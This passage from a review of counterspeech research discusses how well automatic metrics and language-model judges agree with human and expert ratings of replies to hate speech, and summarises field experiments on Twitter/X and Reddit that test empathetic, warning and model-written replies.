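Cima and colleagues used EmoAtlas, a program that scores a text for eight emotions, and sorted the rated replies by the strongest emotion in each. Replies in which anger was strongest seemed significantly less persuasive than the others. Those that expressed trust or anticipation did best. Joyful replies also scored rather low, especially on steering the conversation back to civility, perhaps because cheerfulness seems out of place in a quarrel. The strongest emotion in the toxic comment made no significant difference.

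This supports the usual advice against angry counterspeech, but only weakly. Nobody varied the anger while keeping the rest of the reply the same, and the angry replies may have come mostly from the fine-tuned models, which raters disliked anyway. The statements also covered civility, which an angry reply is unlikely to promote. The raters did not judge whether anger shows a targeted group that someone is on their side. They also knew that a reply might be machine-written, because one of the statements was that AI had generated it.

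### Testing the gap between the two rankings

Cima and colleagues merged the human ratings into one overall ranking for each group of raters, using the same method as for the indicators. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many of the 21 pairs formed by the seven configurations appear in the same order in both rankings.

| Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order | Tau | Exact p-value (two-sided) |
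|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without context and raters with context | 17 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Indicators and raters without context | 10 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Indicators and raters with context | 6 | −0.43 | 0.24 |
| Indicators using BERTScore and raters with context | 3 | −0.71 | 0.03 |

The paper reports the taus, and the p-values can be calculated by counting possible orders. If two rankings are unrelated, all 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 orders are equally likely. According to the table in *Revisiting the Kendall Tau Statistic and Kendall's Tau Table Giving P-values* (Chastek and Rahman, 2005), 602 of these orders give a tau of −0.43 or lower, and another 602 give 0.43 or higher. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,204 / 5,040, or 0.24, which means that unrelated rankings would give a tau at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time.

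The negative correlation is therefore not established. The −0.71 reaches the 5% threshold, but it is the most extreme of six comparisons between three versions of the indicators and two groups of raters. Multiplying its p-value by six, the standard strict correction, gives 0.18. That correction is probably too strict because the three versions resemble one another, but the result is still borderline at best. Cima and colleagues suggest that negative correlations this strong could help researchers build models that predict human judgements, but seven configurations provide very little evidence for this.

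Small numbers like this are a common problem in research on text generation. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) compared human and automatic scores for generated text and found that most correlations between the two were not significant when whole systems were compared. The correlations for single sentences were all significant but fairly weak.

The two rankings also combine different properties, and relevance is the only one of the original six that counts in both. The four fine-tuned configurations all scored better than the three unmodified ones on diversity, readability and adaptation. But the baseline was one of the better configurations, so models scored higher on adaptation for moving away from good replies. The three unmodified configurations did better on toxicity and similarity of writing style, and the raters also preferred them. A merged ranking that gave those two properties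 more weight could have matched the raters' ranking much better.

The two methods disagreed even on relevance. Raters found the baseline's replies more relevant than those of all four fine-tuned configurations. On ROUGE, the baseline scored higher than two of them and lower than the other two, so ROUGE matched the raters' judgments in half of the comparisons, no better than chance.

Cima and colleagues had people rate only the best and worst configurations of each kind, which left 29 of the 36 unrated. Choosing extremes tends to exaggerate any relationship that exists, so a tau for all 36 would probably be closer to zero. But extremes should also make it easier to detect that an indicator works. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) makes the same point about summaries, that systems of similar quality are much harder to tell apart than systems that differ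 a lot. Indicators that can't pick the better system when their own scores are far apart are unlikely to do so when the scores are close.

Even without a correlation coefficient, the results show that the merged ranking disagreed with the human raters. Among the configurations that only adapt their replies, the merged ranking put the model tuned on counter-narratives and Reddit talk first and the unmodified model given the conversation last. Among those that adapt and personalise, it also put a fine-tuned model first and an unmodified one last. Both groups of raters scored the two top-ranked models significantly below the baseline and the two bottom-ranked models level with it or above it.

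This finding comes from one model, LLaMA2-13B, released in 2023, and may not apply to others. Cima and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, but only on the indicators. Its scores differed significantly from LLaMA2-13B's on all seven but were better on only some.

*Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* reported similar results when it compared human ratings of individual replies with BLEU, METEOR (a similar word-matching score), ROUGE-L and BERTScore. None of the scores correlated significantly with relevance, factuality, cogency or correctness, although some correlations were moderate in size. By contrast, the strategy classifiers of Zheng and colleagues ranked six models almost exactly as experts did on denouncing and stating facts, with classifiers and experts judging the same attribute, one at a time.

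Cima and colleagues could have run a better test without more ratings by having people rate ten replies from each of 14 configurations across the whole ranking, or 140 replies in total. A tau of −0.43 becomes significant at the 5% level with 14 items, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values for Kendall's Rank Correlation Coefficient τ̂*.

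## Language models as judges

Cima and colleagues needed 4,797 people to rate 140 replies. A model judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare replies, can answer the same questions about thousands of replies without anyone having to read the hate speech. Model judges also cost less. For *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024) paid $1,830 for human ratings and about $123 for OpenAI's models, which rated the same replies and had also written some of them. But a model always returns a score, whether or not it is meaningful, so researchers have to check its judgments against people's.

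### What goes into the prompt

A prompt for a model judge usually contains some of the following parts, here with invented wording for relevance:

- a task: "You will see a hateful message and a reply. Rate the reply."
- a definition: "Relevance is how well the reply addresses the message's topic and claim."
- a scale, ideally with a description of each score: "1 means the reply would fit under any message."
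- examples that people have already scored, such as reply C ("please be kind to everyone") with a 1
- steps: "Find the group and the claim in the message. Check whether the reply deals with them. Then choose a score."

The prompt then gives the message and the reply, and the model returns a number, sometimes with an explanation. Researchers call a prompt without examples zero-shot and one with examples few-shot. They call prompts with steps chain-of-thought, though some of these prompts don't let the model write out any reasoning.

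Small choices in the prompt affect the scores. Model judges tend to be lenient, so the prompt in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* instructs them to use the whole scale and pick the lower score when unsure. It also requests six scores at once, which is efficient, but a good impression of one quality may raise the scores for the others.

### Rating one reply or comparing two

A model can also compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one or call a tie. But a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Nine systems need nine ratings per message, while comparing every pair takes 36 judgments.

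When a model compares two replies, it may favour whichever comes first (or second) in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped. A reply wins if the model prefers it in both orders. If the model picks the reply in the same position both times, it has responded to the position, and the fair result is a tie.

### Several aspects instead of one score

Jones and colleagues based their criteria on NGO guidelines. They had models score each reply from 1 to 5 stars on five aspects: opposition, specificity, relatedness, toxicity and fluency. Opposition is how far a reply contradicts the hateful message, however weak its argument. Specificity is how focused and well supported the argument is. These two scores distinguish the failures of replies B and C in the running example. B agrees with message M ("immigrants never work and only take benefits"), so it should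 get 1 star for opposition. C mildly opposes M but should get 1 star for specificity.

They collected 180 replies that DialoGPT, ChatGPT and the open chatbot Vicuna wrote to hateful messages from MT-CONAN. Thirteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test rated the replies, and so did four model judges, including Prometheus, an open model trained to evaluate text. The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the workers' overall score and each model's ratings, first for its single overall score and then for the average of its five aspect scores.

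| Judge | One overall score | Average of five aspects |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Prometheus | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every judge did far better than ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore, whose correlations were slightly negative. Asking about each aspect separately helped the two open models but not OpenAI's. One reply to an anti-immigrant message spoke of a nation founded by immigrants and of respect for everyone. The workers gave it 4 stars overall. Vicuna gave it 1, explaining that it might escalate the conflict, but its scores on the separate aspects were much more sensible, with 5 for opposition, 5 for lack of toxicity and 1 for specificity.

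The correlations probably overstate how well the models judge counterspeech. DialoGPT's replies were often incoherent and the newer models' replies were mostly decent, so a judge could get a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. Among ChatGPT's replies alone, the workers' scores varied so little that Jones and colleagues considered the correlations uninformative.

They also suspect that GPT-4 has self-enhancement bias, a judge's preference for text like its own, because it rated Vicuna's replies lower than the workers did. Vicuna judged some of its own replies, so the same bias might have brought its ratings closer to the workers' ratings if the workers also liked those replies.

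### Contests between systems

Zubiaga and colleagues used JudgeLM, an open model trained on judgments written by GPT-4, to rank the nine sets of replies whose overlap scores agreed poorly with human preferences. In each comparison, JudgeLM saw a hateful message and two replies from different sets. The reply it preferred earned its set one point, and a tie earned each set half a point.

Three people judged 720 of these contests, 36 for each of 20 messages. All three judged the same 288 and split the rest. Their agreement on the shared contests was moderate (average kappa 0.42 for messages from CONAN and 0.58 for MT-CONAN). Zubiaga and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between JudgeLM's ranking of the nine sets and the human ranking, compared with 0.50 for BERTScore, the best of the older scores.

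The points the paper reports for the largest version of JudgeLM don't support a rho that high. The paper ranks the human-written replies third, but they won only 9.0% of JudgeLM's points, which puts them sixth. Ordering the sets by points lowers rho to 0.70. The 9.0% is not a misprint, since the nine shares add up to 100% and reproduce the Pearson correlation of 0.73 that the paper also reports. JudgeLM still did better than BERTScore, but by a smaller margin, and the comparison is based on nine sets.

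JudgeLM considerably undervalued the human-written replies, which people ranked second. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that this was because JudgeLM gave higher scores to long, detailed replies, while the annotators preferred short, direct ones, and because it could not tell true details from invented ones. JudgeLM also gave high scores to refusals. Llama 2 sometimes answered a hateful message by apologising that, as an AI, it could not write something that promotes hate speech. Posted as a reply, this would rebut nothing, and readers would wonder whom it was addressed to. People ranked the unmodified Llama 2 eighth of nine, but it came fourth on JudgeLM's points.

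### CSEval and prompts fitted to expert scores

Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CSEval*, built the largest collection of expert ratings for testing model judges. It contains 7,926 replies from five systems to 2,223 hateful messages. Five experts, all with a publication or thesis on hate speech or counterspeech, scored four dimensions:

- Relevance (1 to 5): whether the reply addresses the message's central theme.
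- Coherence (1 to 5): whether it gives specific, logical arguments against the prejudice in the message.
- Aggressiveness (1 to 5, lower is better): how confrontational or insulting it is.
- Suitableness (1 to 3): whether someone could post it without editing.

Suitableness, which is close to adequacy, was the dimension the experts disagreed on most. In the first round of ratings, average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.47. After the experts discussed their differences, alpha rose to 0.68 on a new sample. They then divided the remaining replies among themselves, so most replies were scored by only one expert.

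Hengle and colleagues used some of the expert scores to improve the judge's prompt:

1. They showed a model some scored replies and asked it to write steps that would lead to such scores. They repeated this with different examples to get many sets of steps.
2. They had the model rate 500 replies with each set and kept the sets whose ratings correlated best with the experts'.
3. They showed the model the three replies on which it had differed most from the experts and asked it to revise the steps.
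4. They used the set with the highest correlation for the final test.

The table gives Spearman's rho with the expert scores.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Aggressiveness | Suitableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, definition only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3, fitted steps | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Mistral, definition only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Mistral, fitted steps | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
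| GPT-4, definition only | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, fitted steps | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt, since GPT-4 with only a definition beat both open models with fitted steps. GPT-4 averaged 0.43 over the four dimensions with a definition, 0.53 with steps it wrote without seeing expert scores, and 0.58 with fitted steps, so most of its improvement came from having steps at all. For Mistral, fitted steps were no better than unfitted ones.

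Hengle and colleagues also combine the four dimensions into one score:

combined = (relevance + coherence + (6 − aggressiveness) + (2 × suitableness − 1)) / 4

The last two terms reverse the scale for aggressiveness and stretch the scale for suitableness to run from 1 to 5. A reply that scores 5 for relevance, 4 for coherence, 2 for aggressiveness and 3 for suitableness gets 4.5 overall. The paper's example has the same scores but a result of 3.5, which is the plain average and would reward a reply for being more aggressive.

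To test the combined score, Hengle and colleagues had three people rank replies by preference and compared their order with the models' using NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that mainly rewards putting the best items first. All the model judges scored between 0.86 and 0.90, which the paper calls excellent. But short lists can score high even in random order. For example, five replies with values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 score 0.86 on average when ordered at random. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models rank replies as people do.

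### Twelve open models against the experts

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin ran a more demanding test in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. They used 1,400 human-written replies from the CSEval collection, which experts had scored on the same four dimensions. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored each reply using three kinds of prompt: a definition only, a definition with scored examples, and a definition with steps, giving 36 combinations of model and prompt for each dimension.

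Alali and colleagues measured agreement with linear-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to its size. They also had the models compare 454 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same message. They took the experts' preference to be the reply with the better expert score, or a tie if the scores were equal. The table gives the best result among the 36 combinations. For the last column, they turned each model's ratings of single replies into preferences in the same way.

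| Dimension | Single ratings, weighted kappa | Single ratings, rho | Direct comparisons, kappa | Comparisons derived from ratings, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Suitableness | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Even the best results were low. In single ratings, no combination did better than chance on suitableness, the dimension that matters most for deciding whether to post a reply. Comparing replies to different messages was harder still, with a best kappa of 0.13 over about 7,000 pairs. Neither examples nor steps helped consistently. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family in pairwise comparisons, but not by much.

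Four of the models gave a 1 to every reply in 47 of their 48 combinations. Alali and colleagues allowed the models to output only a valid score, with no reasoning, and these four may simply have returned the first permitted score. Strict grading probably doesn't explain the 1s, because 1 is the worst score for relevance but the best for aggressiveness. A model that always gives a 1 for suitableness still matches the experts on half the replies, because the experts gave a 1 to 693 of 1,386. Its kappa is 0, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance.

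For the models that did vary their scores, rating replies one at a time sometimes worked better than comparing them directly. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.35 when preferences were derived from its individual ratings and 0.25 when it compared replies directly. Ties are one plausible reason, since the experts' scores were equal in about half the pairs. Two separate ratings of 2 automatically produce a tie, while a model that has to choose between two texts may tend to pick one.

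### The right order with the wrong scores

The gap between rho and kappa in the first two columns is easier to see in a small example. Suppose the experts give three replies 1, 2 and 3, and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, so rho is 1. Linear-weighted kappa compares the average gap between the paired scores with the gap that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed gap ÷ average gap expected by chance)

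The observed gap is always 2. The chance gap is the average gap when each expert score is paired with each model score. The nine gaps are 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and 2, which average 2, so kappa is 1 − 2/2 = 0. A model that scores one point too high each time, giving 2, 3 and 4, gets a kappa of 0.18, although it also gets the order exactly right.

A judge that orders replies perfectly but is slightly lenient could therefore have a kappa of 0.19. The model and prompt with that kappa here didn't order replies perfectly, since their rho was only 0.36. But the example explains how one model could have a rho of 0.43 for aggressiveness and a kappa of 0.07. Most earlier studies of counterspeech judges report a rank correlation, which can't show whether a judge's 4 means the same as an expert's 4.

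Leniency is easier to fix than a wrong ranking. A researcher can have people score a sample, find that the model's scores are two points too high, and subtract two, but no similar adjustment will correct the order in which the model ranks responses.

### Models that agree with one another

OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from different developers, usually made the same choice when they compared the coherence of two replies (kappa 0.76). In the same comparisons, OLMo's kappa with the experts was 0.21. Across all dimensions and prompts, OLMo's average kappa on pairs with the same message was 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. The gap was widest for suitableness, where OLMo's kappa reached 0.75 with another model and never exceeded 0.04 with the experts.

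The models may have learned similar preferences from similar training data, perhaps including one for long, courteous answers. Whatever the cause, agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* averages the scores of three model judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge's preferences but not of a preference that all three share.

This also weakens Alali and colleagues' suggestion to use model judges as a filter and send people only the replies on which the models disagree. On suitableness, the filter would not send people the many replies on which the models agree with one another but not with the experts.

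### Whether the experts are a good yardstick

Some of the disagreement may come from the experts' scoring. They gave 80% of the 1,400 replies a 1 or 2 for relevance, and 95% a 1 or 2 for coherence. These scores are surprisingly harsh, since people wrote the replies specifically to answer the messages.

Hengle and colleagues do not explain the low scores. An early version of their paper includes two human-written replies that got 4.1 and 5.0 for relevance, while none of the replies that Alali and colleagues used got a 5. A scale recorded backwards might be part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because the better models' coherence scores rose and fell with the experts'.

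The experts may have expected a full argument even when they scored relevance. One message in the early version claimed that Black people were in the country illegally and could not work. A generated reply asked whether it was fair to say this of an entire racial group. The question is clearly about the message, but Hengle and colleagues report average scores of 2.1 for relevance and 1.0 for suitableness. If the experts marked questions down in this way, short human replies would score badly, and a model that followed the written definition of relevance would give different scores from the experts.

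The two studies also differ in how much the replies vary in quality. The generated replies ranged from the often clumsy output of older systems to GPT-4's, while the human-written replies are probably closer in quality. On the generated replies, Llama 3 and Mistral reached a rho of 0.16 to 0.36 for suitableness. On the human-written ones, no model exceeded 0.05, including newer models from the same two families. Telling an acceptable reply from a good one is harder than spotting a broken one, and it is now the more important task because current systems rarely write broken replies.

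The twelve models also date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models are far more capable. Alali and colleagues left out closed models so that others could repeat the work. GPT-4 did much better than the open models in CSEval, so a current leading model would probably beat all twelve. But it could not agree closely with expert scores that are inconsistent, so any new test should also report how well a second group of experts agrees with the first.

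### When a ranking is enough

Many uses of a judge require only a ranking of replies. A tool can draft five replies to M and show the best one without determining whether that reply deserves a 3 or a 5. A researcher choosing between two systems doesn't need exact scores either.

*Deconstructing Stereotypes* is an encouraging case. Its three judges were small, but two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B, are recent. They rated the replies Ministral generated under the four prompts that the native speakers compared. The table gives their English ratings, averaged over six qualities.

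| Prompt | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 4.56 | 3.89 |
| Message and a summary of the stereotype | 4.38 | 3.64 |
| Message and details of the stereotype | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| Message, summary and details | 4.88 | 4.63 |

The judges gave higher scores than the people did, despite the instruction to prefer low scores, but they ranked the four prompts in the same order. They also matched the people's order in Italian and in Spanish, even though the order in Spanish was different. All the replies in this comparison came from one model, so a preference for that model's style could not favour one prompt over another. The differences people saw between the prompts were also fairly large, which makes the order easier to get right.

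Comparing different systems is riskier. As with trained classifiers, a judge's mistakes do little harm to a ranking if they affect all the systems equally. But if one system writes long replies and the judge tends to rate longer replies higher, judging ten thousand more replies will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Before using a judge to compare systems, a researcher should have people compare a sample of replies from the same systems, and check whether the judge still agrees with them when the replies are of similar length.

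As with classifiers, a good ranking is not enough when a platform acts on each score. If the platform posts every reply that gets at least 4 out of 5 and the judge's scores are two points too high, it will post replies that experts would give a 2. A ranking also can't show that every candidate is bad. If the only drafts for M were B and C, the judge would have to put one of them first, even though the platform should post neither.

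## Experiments on real users and their behaviour

A crowd worker or a model judge can rank reply A ("most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes") above reply C ("please be kind to everyone"), but the ranking doesn't show whether the person who posted message M ("immigrants never work and only take benefits") will delete it. Measuring that requires posting the reply and observing what the person does.

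Few researchers have tested counterspeech on real users. Most of their experiments ran on Twitter (now X) and used a similar method. The researchers searched for hateful posts, read them to remove false positives, and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to groups. Accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary users then replied to the people in some groups but not to those in the control group. Some weeks later, the researchers counted the posts that people in every group had deleted and the new ones they had written.

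### The same words from different accounts

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) kept the reply constant and varied who sent it. His 242 subjects had tweeted a slur against Black people at another user in August or September 2015. All were white men as far as he could tell, though many were anonymous. The men in the four treated groups received the same reminder that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". The accounts that sent it appeared to belong to a white or a Black man, and had either at most ten followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

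Only the white accounts with many followers had a significant effect. In the first week, the men they had answered used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. The difference was 0.16 over the first two weeks and 0.11 over the first month. After two months, Munger could no longer detect a difference.

The behavioural effects differed across the four kinds of account, but any score of a reply's quality computed from the text alone would be identical for all four.

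Among the 84 men who showed a real name or photo, those who heard from a Black account with few followers used the slur more afterwards. Each group had only about 17 men, so this could easily be chance. The result still matters for people who answer hate aimed at themselves, because a Black user with few followers is a very typical target of such abuse.

### Empathy, warnings and jokes

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, did the opposite and varied the text while keeping the accounts neutral. From November 2020 to January 2021, they replied to people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets, and they followed 1,350 users for four weeks. There were three kinds of reply:

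- empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this"
- a warning of consequences, such as a reminder that friends and family could see the tweet
- humour, in the form of an animal picture with a caption such as "It's time to stop tweeting"

Users who received the empathetic reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet than the control group, and they posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the four weeks. Warnings and humour had no significant effect, but the humorous reply was a picture telling people to stop tweeting, which is a poor test of wittier replies such as the one about the foreign surgeon.

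The effect of empathy is less certain after correction for multiple tests. Hangartner and colleagues tested six outcomes, and the correction raises the p-value for deletion from 0.009 to 0.053 and the one for xenophobic tweets from 0.056 to 0.112.

Users in the empathy group also posted 91.6 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly. The reply may therefore have led them to tweet less without making them less hostile.

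### Taking the target's perspective

In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), a team that overlapped with the earlier one, compared several versions of the empathetic reply. They followed 2,102 users, most of them probably American, for four weeks in the winter of 2021–22. One version asked the tweet's author to imagine belonging to the targeted group and reading the tweet. Another began "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and compared that experience with the target's. In a third, the person replying mentioned a friend or colleague from the group who had received such tweets. A fourth message, used as a benchmark, only disapproved of the language.

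In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% after disapproval and 8.7% after one of the three perspective messages. The difference between 5.1% and 8.7% is significant (p = 0.003), but the differences among the three perspective messages are not. The disapproval message had no significant effect on deletion, though it began "I understand you're angry", much like the courteous openings that Cima and colleagues' raters liked.

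None of the messages significantly reduced later xenophobic tweets. Such tweets made up only 0.6% of the control group's tweets and 0.3% of the treated groups', so the trial could hardly have detected a fall. The measure was also narrow, because a tweet counted only if it contained a listed keyword and Perspective gave it at least a 50% probability of severe toxicity. M, which contains no slur or swear word, would probably not count.

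The trial also showed that an author's visible reaction can be a misleading sign of whether counterspeech worked. Of the 418 answers to the counterspeech, only 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied. Yet deletions rose by 3.6 percentage points among the 1,093 people who received a perspective message, so about 39 of them deleted a tweet they would otherwise have left up, most presumably without answering.

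Gennaro and colleagues also measured how bystanders reacted. Xenophobic tweets in the control group received 1.98 likes on average, compared with 0.91 for those that drew a perspective message (p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction for multiple tests). They counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but this explains little of the gap. Deleting an extra 3.6% of tweets with about two likes each would lower the average by only 0.07. Bystanders probably held back, though likes measure only what they were willing to endorse in public. *Echoes of Norms* studied bystanders' reactions more directly, but in a simulated community with 27 selected hateful messages.

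### A bot on Reddit

Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, automated the whole process with a bot. It monitored two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for personal attacks and answered each one after three to six minutes with a reply assembled from ready-made phrases. The researchers compared 454 users who received a reply with 437 users of other communities who did not, over the 60 days before and after.

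Personal attacks fell from 2.3% to 1.7% of users' comments after a disapproving reply, from 2.1% to 1.4% after a reminder of general norms, and from 2.5% to 2.0% after an appeal to empathy. In the control group, they made up 1.9% of comments before and 2.0% after. The effects of the three kinds of reply did not differ significantly.

This was a quasi-experiment, because whether users received a reply depended on their community. Bilewicz and colleagues recommend a fully randomised test. Their choice of users probably matters as much. They included only users who commented at least as often after the reply as before it, which leaves out anyone the bot drove away or quietened. Hangartner and colleagues' empathy group became much quieter, so this exclusion could hide a large part of the effect of replies.

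The other problem is that a treated user's "before" period ended with the attack that triggered the bot, while a control user's ended on a random date. For someone who posted 200 comments in 60 days, that one attack is 0.5% of the total, about as large as the drops that followed the bot's replies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the periods were divided.

*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026) describes a similar bot for all of Reddit. One model detects insults in new comments, the bot posts a calming reply, and the same model counts the user's insults before and after the reply. People tend to insult others when they are unusually angry, and most calm down without help, so even a useless bot would seem to work in a simple before-and-after comparison. Such an experiment therefore needs a control group of similar users who have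 just insulted someone but received no reply from the bot.

### Replies written by a language model

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran the trial most relevant to generated replies. In June and July 2024, they found people who had posted hateful messages on X and assigned them to five groups. One group received no reply. Two received a fixed message that people had written in advance, either an appeal to empathy or a warning of consequences. The other two received an appeal or a warning that Llama 3 70B wrote in response to their particular post. The analysis covers 2,664 users over two weeks.

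| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Model-written, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Model-written, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

The fixed warning was the clearest success. Users who received it wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group (p = 0.022), a fall of about 11%. The evidence that the model's replies backfired is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People who received the model's warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than people who received the fixed warning, after adjustment for differences between users, but about as many as people who received no reply.

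The model's appeal to empathy did worse than no reply on one outcome. Users who received it were 2.89 points less likely to delete their post than the control group (p = 0.035). The fixed appeal to empathy lowered deletion almost as much (2.62 points, p = 0.055), so the drop is more likely due to the appeal to empathy than to the use of a model.

Toxicity also rose more after the model's appeal than after the fixed one. The gap was 6.75 points before adjusting for users' earlier toxicity and other characteristics, and 2.80 points after. In a randomised trial, a shift like that usually means the groups differed by chance from the start. Neither appeal differed significantly from no reply on this outcome.

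Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons, and four were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. If the replies had no effect, about one would be significant by chance. None of the four would pass a strict correction for making 18 comparisons, which would require a p-value below about 0.003.

### Why the trials disagree about empathy

An empathetic reply raised deletions by 8.4 points in the 2020–21 trial and 3.6 points the following winter, but lowered them by 2.6 points in 2024. Bär and colleagues modelled their fixed messages on those of Hangartner and colleagues, so the wording is unlikely to explain much of the reversal. The upper end of the 2024 trial's 95% confidence interval for the fixed appeal is an increase of only about 0.1 points, so the trial did not simply miss a small benefit.

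Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile and that people who post hate there now face fewer repercussions. Subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes, reacted worse than other users to the model's appeals, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The studies also searched for different keywords and probably reached different kinds of people. Warnings had no significant effect in 2020–21 but the best result in 2024, when they mentioned damage to the author's reputation. These trials are therefore better evidence about a particular platform in a particular year than about empathy or warnings in general.

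### Why raters liked what failed on X

Cima and colleagues found that raters scored some contextualised replies higher than generic ones, while Bär and colleagues found that contextualised replies did worse than generic ones on X. These findings don't directly conflict, because the two teams define the terms differently. For Bär and colleagues, a contextualised reply is one that a model wrote for the particular post, and a generic reply is a fixed message. For Cima and colleagues, a generic reply is one that a model writes from the toxic message alone, and a contextualised reply also uses the conversation or the author's history. The contextualised replies that did worse on X were therefore close to Cima and colleagues' generic baseline.

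None of these trials tested replies that used the thread or the author's past comments, the kind of context that raters favoured. Such replies might work better than plain model-written ones, or they might alarm people who notice that a stranger has read their old posts.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Raters predicted whether an author would return to the conversation civilly, while Bär and colleagues recorded what authors actually did. Raters scored courteous model-written replies well, but model-written appeals to empathy did not make authors on X more likely to delete their posts. Reddit users in political communities may also behave differently from people who post hate on X.

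Bär and colleagues suspect that people recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived. Their design can't test this, because the fixed replies were written by people and also did not mention the post. Adding tailored replies written by people and fixed replies written by a model would separate the effect of who wrote the reply from the effect of tailoring it.

### Conversations and advertisements

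A longer exchange might do more than a single reply. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with users who had posted toxic comments. In an analysis of 390 observations, the users' average toxicity afterwards was slightly lower than without the conversation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.48). The confidence interval ranges from a fall more than three times as large as the estimate to a rise, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

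Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tried to reach people before they posted. They selected 73,136 users of X in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate, and for 20 weeks they targeted about half of them with advertisements featuring a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities. This is by far the largest trial of speech against online hate, though the video was not counterspeech in the sense of a reply.

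Hate posts, including reposts, fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to see the advertisements. X showed an advertisement to only 45.8% of that group, so the estimated effect on people who received one is 2.5 ÷ 0.458, or about 5.5%. About three quarters of the reduction lasted through the following four months. The group also posted 4.6% less overall, so here too some of the decline in hate posts may reflect lower activity. The more hateful half of the users did not change significantly.

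The advertisements may have done more by reducing the audience for hate. Jahani and colleagues looked at 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often reposted. For each extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the advertisements, participants' reposts of its hate fell by 2.9%. From this they estimate an average fall of about 53%, assuming the same rate holds at much higher levels of exposure. This result agrees with the drop in likes that Gennaro and colleagues found, and both suggest that bystanders may be easier to influence than people who write hateful posts.

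### What can be learned without an experiment

Researchers can study existing replies without posting any themselves. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years, starting at the height of the migrant crisis in 2015. They used classifiers to label the replies and measured how much hate, toxicity and extremity followed.

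Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they contained no facts. This supports the advice against insults and suggests that a reply like "I like living next to people from abroad" may do as much as A, though it contains no statistics. Sarcasm could also help, especially where organised extremist groups were active.

As with Yu and colleagues' Reddit data, people may be more likely to post insults in threads that would have stayed vicious anyway. Lasser and colleagues reduce this problem by matching, or comparing cases that were similar before the reply. Matching accounts only for differences the researchers measured. If two threads look alike but the one that received the reply has just been shared on an extremist forum, the researchers will wrongly attribute the hate that follows to the reply.

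The same pattern did appear in pairs of tweets, in whole discussions and from day to day. A hidden cause would have to act at all three levels to explain it, which makes the finding more credible, but the evidence is still weaker than random assignment would provide.

### Predicting the outcome instead of observing it

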